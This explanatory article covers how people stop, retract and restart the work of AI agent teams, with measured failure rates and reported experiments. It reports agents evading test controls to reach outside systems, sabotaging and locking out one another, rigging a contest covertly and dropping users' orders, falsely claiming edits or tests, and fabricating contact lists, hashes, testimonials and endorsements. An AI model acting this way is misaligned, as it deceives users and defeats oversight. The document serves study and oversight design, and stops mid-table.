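# Human Moderation of AI Agent Teams: Stopping, Retracting and Restarting Their Work

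## What a moderator of an AI agent team does

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code runner. An agent team is several agents that work on one goal and can see or use one another's output. Such teams now do research, programming and mathematics for hours or days at a time, and somebody has to decide when a piece of their work is mistaken, finished or no longer worth the money. A moderator is a person who watches a team and can stop, retract or restart its work.

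An early team of web search agents built by the AI company Anthropic showed the need for a moderator. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), the first versions would start 50 helpers for a simple question or search endlessly for sources that did not exist. Agents distracted one another with updates and kept working after they had enough to answer. Engineers found these faults by running the same prompts and tools in a simulation and watching the agents work step by step. As part of the fix, they wrote limits into the instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten helpers for complex research. Such limits reduce the work spent on easy questions. They also end the search for a nonexistent source after about ten calls, but they don't help the agent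 determine whether the source exists.

### How an agent team works

Anthropic's system had a common design, in which a lead agent divided the user's question into parts and started a helper for each. Every helper had its own context, which is the text a model has in front of it when it acts: its instructions, its earlier steps and the pages it has read. Context size is limited, in this system to 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent first saved its plan to a separate memory. The helpers searched in parallel and sent back condensed findings. The lead agent, also a model, read them and decided whether to start more helpers or finish.

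People accept the complexity of agent teams because the teams work. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Separate contexts let the helpers work independently, but each helper has only the information that others pass to it. When the lead agent gave out a task as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. In the 2025 design, the lead agent could not correct helpers while they worked. It also waited for a whole batch of helpers to finish, so one helper on a hopeless search could delay the whole team.

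Many teams also keep a shared record, such as files, task lists, message boards or libraries, through which agents read one another's work. A correction posted there does not reach every agent at once. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, a design study for nuclear plant control rooms, points out that an agent acts on a snapshot of its context taken when its turn begins. It cannot see anything that happens while it composes its answer unless the software interrupts it or calls it again. An agent can therefore reason well but rely on a result that another agent has just withdrawn.

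### The stopping rules that frameworks offer

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the work ends. Programmers rarely have to invent one, because the frameworks (software libraries for building agent teams) supply them. Microsoft's *Termination*, a page from the manual of its AutoGen framework, lists eleven, which a programmer can combine with AND and OR. A run can end

- after a set number of messages, tokens or seconds;
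- when a message contains a chosen word, such as "TERMINATE";
- when a chosen agent replies, or any agent sends a certain kind of message or calls a certain function;
- when an agent hands the task to a named recipient, which can be a person;
- when something outside the run, such as a stop button, orders it;
- when a test that the programmer has written comes out true.

Other frameworks offer similar limits. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can cap the number of turns that use tools and the dollars spent. Without either cap, the agent runs until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time on an instruction like "improve this codebase". Docker, whose software packages and runs programs, lets developers set a budget for an agent and records runs that stopped because the money ran out separately from completed runs. A moderator who comes back in the morning needs that record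 because an unfinished report can look a lot like a finished one.

Caps on consumption limit the bill and are well worth having, but producing a worthless proof consumes about as much as producing a sound one. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, halts a team after a maximum number of steps, mainly to catch agents stuck in a loop. But LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* also warns that a complex job can legitimately reach the limit, and suggests raising it in that case. Someone has to look at the work to know whether the agents are looping or just need more steps.

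Microsoft's own worked example shows the trouble on a small scale. One agent writes a haiku about Paris and a second criticises it. The run is capped at three messages, including the user's request, so it ends before the poet can answer the criticism. The criticism is also wrong, because the critic counts four syllables in "Gentle rain whispers", which has five. In a later version, the run ends as soon as the word "APPROVE" appears, which in practice means when the critic is satisfied with the poem. The word is easy to check for, but it is only as reliable as the judgement of the critic, which miscounted the syllables in the earlier version.

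A handoff leaves the question for a person to answer. The only item on Microsoft's list that could examine the work itself is a test the programmer writes, which might, for instance, run a program's test suite. The result is only as reliable as the test, and for much research nobody knows how to write one.

Hildebrandt objects more generally to letting agents converse until the task seems complete. A debate may die down because the agents have run out of obvious arguments, or because each has deferred to the other's framing. It may also never die down, because the agents keep answering each other. Hildebrandt would tie completion to what the operators need, so that monitoring continues while the plant is unstable, even if the conversation sounds finished. This argument comes from research on human teams and automation rather than from a trial. But it fits what Anthropic's engineers saw, and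 measurements of agent teams have since found many failures to stop.

### Stopping

The moderator first stops a line of work, meaning a chain of tasks that rest on one shared idea, assumption or result, along with everything launched for it. It helps to begin with the schedule (the task queue, timers and automatic retries). Anthropic built retries into its research system so that a passing fault would not end a long job, but the same feature can restart a job that a person is trying to stop. Next, the moderator cancels the running helpers and the actions they have queued, then removes their access (passwords, keys and network connections). If agents are doing damage at that moment, the moderator should remove access first and deal with half-finished jobs later. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre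 advised in August 2026 that operators be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting them off from the computers that run the model.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, every member of an agent team is a full session with its own context. The developer blog alexop.dev describes an orderly shutdown in which each helper receives a shutdown request and acknowledges it, and the team's files are removed only after all the helpers have shut down. A moderator who kills the lead session first may have killed the agent that was going to send those requests. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that this experimental feature has known limitations in how it shuts down.

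The moderator may also not know about every agent at work. Six national cyber-security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, caution in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) that agents may start sub-agents, or pass tasks down long chains, in ways operators cannot always see. Isolating one machine may not help either when an agent reaches several services, as participants noted at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Stopping an agent may also not stop actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent is stopped, so somebody has to find out whether it is pending, complete or can still be halted.

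A stop can work well when the operator controls the machines. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, as Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

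A stand-down drill tests all this before it is needed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines the drill as a check that an agent told to stand down can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a version for network operators. An employee has a test agent make several harmless simulated changes, with a message to a supplier pending and an account update in the queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's own dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded everything.

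The drill has to include the whole team. In another incident that July, agents from OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by the testing organisation METR, cited by Homeland Security Newswire, roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been communicating through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing the stop command on one agent at a time would have taught a moderator very little about stopping hundreds of agents acting together.

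### Retracting

Stopping a team prevents new damage but leaves its old results in place. To retract a result, a moderator withdraws it and everything the team built on it. Suppose a team has put eight results, A to H, into its shared record, and A turns out to be false. B and C use A, D uses B, F uses C and E, and H uses D and F. E depends on no other result, and G uses E.

The tracing rule is mechanical. The moderator marks A, then marks every result that uses a marked one, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds B and C, the second adds D and F, and the third adds H. The fourth adds nothing, so the marking ends.

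| Result | Uses | Status once A falls | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | retracted | |
| B | A | suspended | at once |
| C | A | suspended | at once |
| D | B | suspended | after B |
| E | nothing | stands | |
| F | C and E | suspended | after C |
| G | E | stands | |
| H | D and F | suspended | after D and F |

F is suspended even though E, one of its two supports, is sound, because "uses" here means "needs". If the team could have derived F from E alone, F would stand. The five suspended results may still be true, since true conclusions can follow from false premises, and a weaker version of A might be enough to restore the whole branch. The moderator therefore suspends these results instead of deleting them, and rechecks them in order, starting with those nearest A.

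Software can do the marking instantly, but only if someone recorded the links. Suppose the record omits that F uses C. The software then suspends B, C, D and H, but not F. The team repairs B and D so that they no longer depend on A, sees that both of H's supports now look sound, and restores H. But H still depends on A through F and C, so the missing link has undone the retraction without leaving any visible error in the record.

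Preparation for retraction starts long before anybody finds an error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, and that logs record which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. They also describe what can happen otherwise, when one agent makes something up, agents downstream accept it as true, and fragmented logs make it hard to find out which agent started it. Hildebrandt would attach a source, a time, a query and a scope to every tool result that an agent relies on. A moderator can use this information to rebuild most of the links. If only summaries are available, the safest course may be to suspend everything that came after A, including E and G if they are newer.

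All of this concerns the team's own record. Changes outside that record need separate repair. For example, halting an agent does not correct the customer records it has already changed.

### Restarting

The moderator has to decide which earlier sound state to restart from and what the agents carry over from the abandoned run.

The latest saved state is often the wrong one to restart from. Anthropic's research system saves its progress at regular checkpoints and resumes from where the agent was when an error occurred, because starting over is expensive and annoys users. This is sensible when a tool crashes, because the work so far is fine. When the work itself is wrong, resuming from the last save restores the mistake. In the eight-result example, the moderator must either go back to a save from before A, losing E and G if they came later, or keep the current state and remove A and its five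 dependents. Removing them saves more work, but going back is safer when the record of links is poor, because a save from before A cannot contain anything derived from it.

Microsoft's haiku example shows how an error can carry over when a team resumes with its conversation intact. After the cap halted the run, a second call let the team continue. The poet read the critic's mistaken syllable count and replaced a correct line, and the critic approved the change. If a moderator had counted the syllables and removed the critic's message before resuming, the first poem would have stood.

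Starting new agents avoids part of the problem. New members of a Claude Code team do not inherit the lead agent's conversation, but they do load the project's shared instruction file, so a false result written there reaches all of them. A moderator who restarts a team has to check the plan, task list, notes and summaries as well as the results, and decide which agents, if any, keep their old contexts. Even then, an agent that has read a withdrawn claim may still be influenced by it.

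A moderator has more to do after a security incident. NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-security agency CISA published voluntary practices for such cases in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should preserve the evidence, pause similar agents as well as the affected ones, and rebuild from verified copies of the model, the software around it and the tool settings. Before restarting, they should test that the monitors and the shutdown mechanism work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A moderator can do the same after an ordinary research error, by running a new check meant to catch mistakes like A on A itself.

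### Before, during or after

A moderator can approve a step before it is taken, monitor the work live and interrupt it, or audit it afterwards and possibly reverse it. The six agencies ask for all three in their guidance.

Of the three, only approval in advance prevents a mistake outright. But the team has to wait for a person, and a person who has to approve everything will soon approve without reading. The guidance reserves advance approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Under the guidance, the designers or operators choose those actions. If the agent decided when to ask permission, it could go ahead without asking.

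Watching live does not slow the team until the moderator interrupts. But the moderator has to keep up, and according to the guidance, agents can work faster than people can monitor them. To address this, Hildebrandt proposes a pause button, meant for thinking as much as for emergencies. The moderator freezes the agents, inspects the evidence, redirects them and lets them continue. A person who arrives late should be able to ask what has changed, what the agents disagree about and which claims current data support, without reading the whole transcript. Agents that were asked and had nothing to add should leave a note saying so, because otherwise a crashed agent could be mistaken for one that agrees.

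Review afterwards is the easiest to organise, and it suits work that the team can still take back. The number of results an error suspends depends on how many have been built on the faulty one by the time it is found. If a check finds an error in A before any other result uses it, no other result is suspended. Finding the error once B and C exist suspends two results, after D and F four, and after H five. An error in E would suspend three (F, G and H), and an error in G or H would suspend none. A moderator who has time for only two checks, and no reason to think one result shakier than another, should check A and E.

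## Failures to stop, measured in agent teams

An agent team can stop too late, by working on after the job is done or has become hopeless, or too early, by handing in unfinished or faulty work as complete. Stopping too late wastes money and can spoil a good result. Stopping too early is usually harder to notice, because the team looks finished and other agents may already be building on its work. Researchers have counted both kinds of failure in older models, and in August 2026 Anthropic published tests of several newer ones.

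### Counting failures in 1,642 runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, each a log of one team's run, from seven open-source frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents playing programmers, testers and managers. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing programs, AppWorld's agents operate simulated apps such as email and a music player, and AG2's agents solve maths problems in conversation. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The teams failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system, though many of the tasks were fairly easy. The programming tasks, for example, included tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, which have solutions that are easy to find online.

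Six experts classified the failures by reading 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They noted what went wrong without choosing categories beforehand, and continued until further reading turned up nothing new. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five new traces, argued over their differences and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 in the final rounds.

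That figure is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two annotators agree on half their labels, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. Correcting for chance matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two annotators who marked almost everything "absent" without reading closely would agree most of the time. A score of 0.88 is high, but the annotators had first spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. It shows that people can learn to apply the definitions consistently, though another group of experts might have drawn up a different list.

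OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set of traces at an average cost of $1.80 each. On traces that people had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones they had not marked. Such labels also depend on which model assigns them. In tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating agent teams, AI judges given the same answers and definitions disagreed about the finer classification. The rates are therefore estimates, but they are good enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

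### Fourteen failures

The taxonomy has three categories and 14 failures, or "failure modes".

| Category | Failure | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to end | 12.4% |
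| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting a conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Wrong checks | 9.1% |

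The shares add up to 100%, so they describe failures rather than runs. The 15.7% for repetition is the share of failures found by the labeller, not the chance that a run repeated itself. The numbers come from the third version of the paper. Some later work still quotes an earlier version based on about 200 traces. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the three categories as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

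Stopping too late, which covers repeated steps and missed endings, accounts for 28.1% of the failures. Stopping too early accounts for 23.5% if missing and wrong checks are included, because a team that hands in a program without checking it properly has also stopped too early. Without those checking failures, it accounts for 6.2%.

### Stopping too late

In one AG2 run, the team was given a maths problem about gift bows that left out how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly answered that the problem couldn't be solved, but the team had no way to submit that answer, and the second agent told the first to continue. When the first agent asked for more information, the second repeated its instruction word for word.

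Agents that keep working can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Another problem asks how much a man with $10,000 spent if he bought three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each. The agents correctly worked out $4,500, but then calculated how much he had left and submitted $5,500. Cemri and colleagues classified this as drifting off the task, but the team would have passed if it had stopped one step sooner.

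Repetition is more ambiguous. In a sample of ChatDev runs, repeated steps appeared in 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. A HyperAgent team plainly wasted work, however, when it was assigned to a bug in a plotting library. It began the same analysis twice in the same words, never reproduced the bug, and went looking for something to edit. Missed endings appeared in none of the successful ChatDev or MetaGPT runs and in about a tenth of the failed ones, so Cemri and colleagues call them a critical failure. This evidence is thin, though, because the percentages suggest only about two affected runs in each system.

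Runaway work also occurs outside the laboratory. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from agents in real use, including endless loops and unlimited retries. It also cites a study in which leading models could not predict when their token budget would run out, which is a good reason to have software outside the agent enforce the budget.

### Stopping too early

A HyperAgent editor said it had changed a function in Flask, a library for building websites, but the function was unchanged and a test failed as a result. In another run, an agent that was supposed to run a test supplied output that it described as "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for running the test and treated the result as a pass.

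Many teams had an agent to check the work, but even when told to be thorough, many of these agents only checked whether the code compiled or whether the programmer had left any "to do" comments. ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled and went through review but crashed or misbehaved in play, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The two systems with explicit checkers, MetaGPT and ChatDev, still had fewer failures overall than the others, so a weak check seems to be better than none.

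A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped early for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, it wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to their software. The article warns that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve, so a moderator should re-examine old stopping rules whenever the model changes.

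### Trading one for the other

A change that makes a team stop sooner may make it stop too early instead of too late. Cemri and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming tasks in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, and the two frameworks failed in nearly opposite ways.

| Failure | ChatDev, runs affected out of 100 | MetaGPT, runs affected out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 96 | 35 |
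| Not recognising when to end | 94 | 3 |
| Ending too early | 1 | 47 |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 16 | 51 |
| Wrong checks | 12 | 32 |

In ChatDev, two agents talk until one of them writes an agreed marker that the task is complete, so the conversation can go on forever if neither writes it. In MetaGPT, each agent does its part and passes the result on, and the run ends after the last agent whether or not the product works. The frameworks differ in other ways too, so this is probably only part of the explanation. With CodeLlama, a much weaker model, both frameworks had many failures of both kinds, with missed endings in 97 and 76 runs and early endings in 25 and 26.

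### What the repairs gained

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems, mainly by changing who could end the work and what had to happen first. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes closed a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered the customer's requirements. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that only the higher-ranking agent in each pair could close a discussion, and told the testing agent to look for unusual cases. ChatDev then succeeded on 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%), up from 8 (25%).

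Their second repair sent the work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until the team reached a maximum number of rounds. Success rose to 40.6%, or 13 of the 32 programs, the largest gain in the study. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises that ChatDev already handled well, the first repair raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3%, and the second raised it to 91.5%.

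The effects of two repairs to AG2 depended on the model. The first repair was a set of new instructions that asked the agents to verify each step and gave them a permitted answer for problems with missing data, which would have let them end the gift-bow conversation. On 200 maths problems, these instructions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. The second repair, a redesigned team in which only a checking agent could end the conversation, reached 85.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-4o, both repairs raised accuracy from about 84% to about 89%.

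All these teams ran on models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are not a reliable guide to how often a current team will fail. At least one of the failures has persisted, however. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents running on three newer models, and repeated steps were the most common failure in all three. With Gemini 3 Flash, repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a rule that halted a run at the first repeated step would have stopped a larger share of the successful runs.

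### Ten to eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested several generations of Claude models. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Some teams organised themselves, some received fixed roles, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work. How a team was organised made little difference.

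Anthropic tracked pull requests, proposed changes to the shared code that take effect only when merged. With the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the merged share fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 opened 876 and 980 requests respectively and closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them, so the agents kept producing work that never reached the game.

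Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files, so they avoided conflicts by not collaborating. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

None of this produced a good game. The games did not run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. A moderator who watched only the merge rate would have seen great progress from one generation to the next, but five minutes of play would have given them reason to send the work back. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction.

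Large teams have since built things that work. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reported that more than 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 had produced a working operating system in eight days. The model was newer, but the task probably helped too, because agents can test whether an operating system starts but have no comparable test of whether a person will enjoy a game.

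### Copies make the same choice

Agents running on the same model with similar contexts tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code exactly the same name. When Anthropic asked a team to have each member build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

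The same thing happened in an earlier project, in which 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how agents working on one large task all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Agents that all make the same choice can overwhelm a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

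For a moderator, this makes agreement among agents weaker evidence than it looks. If five copies of one model approve a proof, all five may have missed the same gap. Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. In the AI Village, a live deployment, several agents came to share false beliefs this way.

### Groups that settle before hearing the evidence

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option. Individual agents knew additional facts that together showed the other option was better, so the group had to share these before voting.

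Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, over 400 episodes per model. Choosing at random would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. As in studies of human groups, the discussion settled on what every member already knew. This is also a way of stopping too early, and it can be hard to spot because the transcript ends in agreement.

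Telling agents to be more suspicious of a consensus might not help. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy while Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent has to discount a scout whose reports keep contradicting the others, but listen to a lone colleague who has a decisive fact. Anthropic notes that making agents more or less trusting would improve one of these skills and worsen the other.

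### Three agents with incompatible orders

Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired the last experiment. Three copies of one model each received an order to translate the same Python program into a different language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own software. Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that all three accepted, while others never settled.

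Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, with dozens of conflicts still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, but in some of those, one agent had first locked out the others and later undid the lockout. More capable agents can take forceful action faster, so a moderator may have less time to intervene even when the episode ends well.

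In many of the truces, the agents left notes apologising, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Stopping there was sensible, because only the people who had given the orders could say which order should stand.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a performance contest among the three versions. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned against being seen to do so. The two losing agents accepted the result and gave up their users' orders. Anthropic counts a settlement that all the agents accept as a truce, but the agents had not asked the users first.

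### Which failures need a person

Better models have clearly reduced some of these failures. Newer Claude models merge their work, detect lies more reliably and usually end conflicts that older ones kept escalating. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, so models may well improve further. In Anthropic's tests, however, models still made identical choices, and only one did well with hidden information. Anthropic did not repeat the 2025 counts of missed endings and weak checks, so it is hard to say how far those failures have fallen.

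A fixed rule can catch a failure that leaves a recognisable trace, whichever model the team uses. In many cases, someone who knows what the work is for must also make a decision.

| Failure | What a fixed rule can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | count them and pause the run at a limit | whether the repetition is getting anywhere |
| A conversation with no end | cap the turns and allow "unsolvable" as an answer | whether to supply what is missing or drop the task |
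| An edit or test that never happened | compare the files and run the test independently | usually nothing |
| Changes that nobody merges | stop new work while too many are waiting | which changes are worth keeping |
| Floods of requests | limit the rate | usually nothing |
| Identical choices | flag duplicate names and projects | whether agreement among copies counts as evidence |
| Facts left out of a discussion | require every agent to list its facts before a vote | whether those are the facts that matter |
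| Incompatible orders | pause agents that keep undoing one another's changes | which order stands |
| A finished product that nobody wants | very little | whether it serves its purpose |

The rule about listing facts is promising because a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. A team could post the lists to its shared record and have a new agent decide from them. That would help only if the agents listed every relevant fact, including those they didn't think were important.

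Rules are weakest where a run fails without producing an error. *MAESTRO* reports that failed runs often finish normally and return a plausible but unusable answer. Software can look for warning signs while a team works, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cautions that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system appear trustworthy. In the translation experiment, a monitor that checked only whether the agents had stopped fighting would have passed almost every Mythos 5 run, including those where the agents dropped two users' orders.

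## The AI Village: shared false beliefs and messages that could not be unsent

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents running on models from competing companies pursue goals together on the open internet. The non-profit Sage started it in April 2025 with four agents and was running 27 by August 2026. The agents' chat, memory files and reasoning are online, so an outsider can often trace a mistake to the message where it began.

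Each agent has its own computer, a Google account with email, and access to a group chat. Staff set a goal, such as raising money for charity, and then mostly watch. In mid-2026 they typically sent one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, according to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026). Binksmith, one of the project's creators, writes many of those messages. In the early months the public could also write in the chat. Some viewers helped, and others sent the agents on pointless errands.

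The agents run for months and their history doesn't fit in a context window, so each one keeps a memory file. After about 40 actions (a click or a message counts as one), the agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session with the file in its context. When the file gets too long, the agent shortens it. Unless a note includes its source, the agent can no longer tell whether it saw something, heard it from another agent or made it up.

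In the project's own review, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky (2026) calls these episodes existence proofs. They show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often. A model wrote the project's timeline summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.

### A contact list that never existed

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By late May the team consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts how o3 made up a budget and a phone, and then a mailing list of 93 people.

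o3 told Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. Now there was a file with the right name and nothing in it, which looks a lot like lost data. The agents recorded the list in their memory files, so later sessions began with a note that it existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so o3 must have made these up as well.

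The agents had a filename, some hashes and one another's notes, but these were not independent evidence, because they all went back to one remark by o3.

Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. On 13 June Binksmith told the agents that no sign-ups had been lost, and that one agent had probably hallucinated the responses and the others had then recorded them in memory.

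The search lasted two hours a day for four days, about a sixth of the 48 hours the agents spent on the goal. It is unclear from either account which correction finally worked. Binksmith's had advantages over a bare denial because it came from staff and explained why the agents remembered a list that didn't exist.

Three days after that message, Opus opened the real sign-up form and found eight responses, though the agents had thought nobody was coming. The list had wasted some of the team's time, but the event went ahead, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear the story.

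### Debates abandoned for bug reports

On 1 September 2025 staff asked the agents, by then seven, to form two teams and debate each other in the chat while one of them judged. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* records that they completed ten debates, but speakers kept missing their turns, often because they were busy preparing on their computers. On the second day Binksmith urged them to stay in the chat and stop writing documents. On the third day Binksmith reminded them of the goal and pointed out that nearly all the "bugs" they had reported were their own misclicks or misunderstandings.

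By the end of the week the agents had given up debating. They built bug trackers, tested suspected faults and wrote memos to the staff. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly tried to file a report on the state of the platform. When it failed, probably because of its own errors, it took this as further proof that the platform was broken.

Late on the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 noted that the agents had been unable to reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested, and that this supported Binksmith's view. It does support that view a little, but a real fault that comes and goes may also fail to reappear. The other 52% were not necessarily real either, because an agent that repeats the same misclick will "reproduce" a bug that doesn't exist. A person watching the agent's screen could have settled many of these cases by seeing where it clicked.

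The agents did know whose instructions to follow. That same week, a viewer emailed them in Russian and told them to start debating. They found the message suspicious, checked with Binksmith and refused to act on it, although Binksmith had been asking them to debate.

Memory probably kept this habit going too. During an earlier contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro had logged one supposed fault after another, and Tekofsky suggests that this led it to see the next misclick as another fault. Its complaints made other agents doubt their own computers. In December 2025 the agents started cataloguing bugs again, but a gentle reminder from staff was enough to stop them, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025). The reminder may have worked because the team included newer models by then, or because the agents were free to choose their own goals that week, so it didn't send them back to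 a task they had been avoiding.

### Three hundred emails

In October 2025 the goal was to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 built a web tool that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. It turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The model-written summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports no replies at all, which is a good reason to check such summaries against the emails.)

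Tekofsky (2025), in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traced Heifer's refusal through the agents' later messages. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". Soon the agents were writing in emails that Heifer had called the tool valuable and tested how fast it loaded, although o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually told people that Heifer was "deploying globally", even though its memory file still contained the rejection alongside Sonnet's claim.

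The Heifer story came from one agent's bad inference, but the false claims the agents made while pursuing their next goal did not start that way. In November the agents promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcasters, and most of the Claude agents started making things up after about five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that healthcare organisations across the country were using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials from fictional teachers.

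| Agents | Emails over the two goals | Accuracy |
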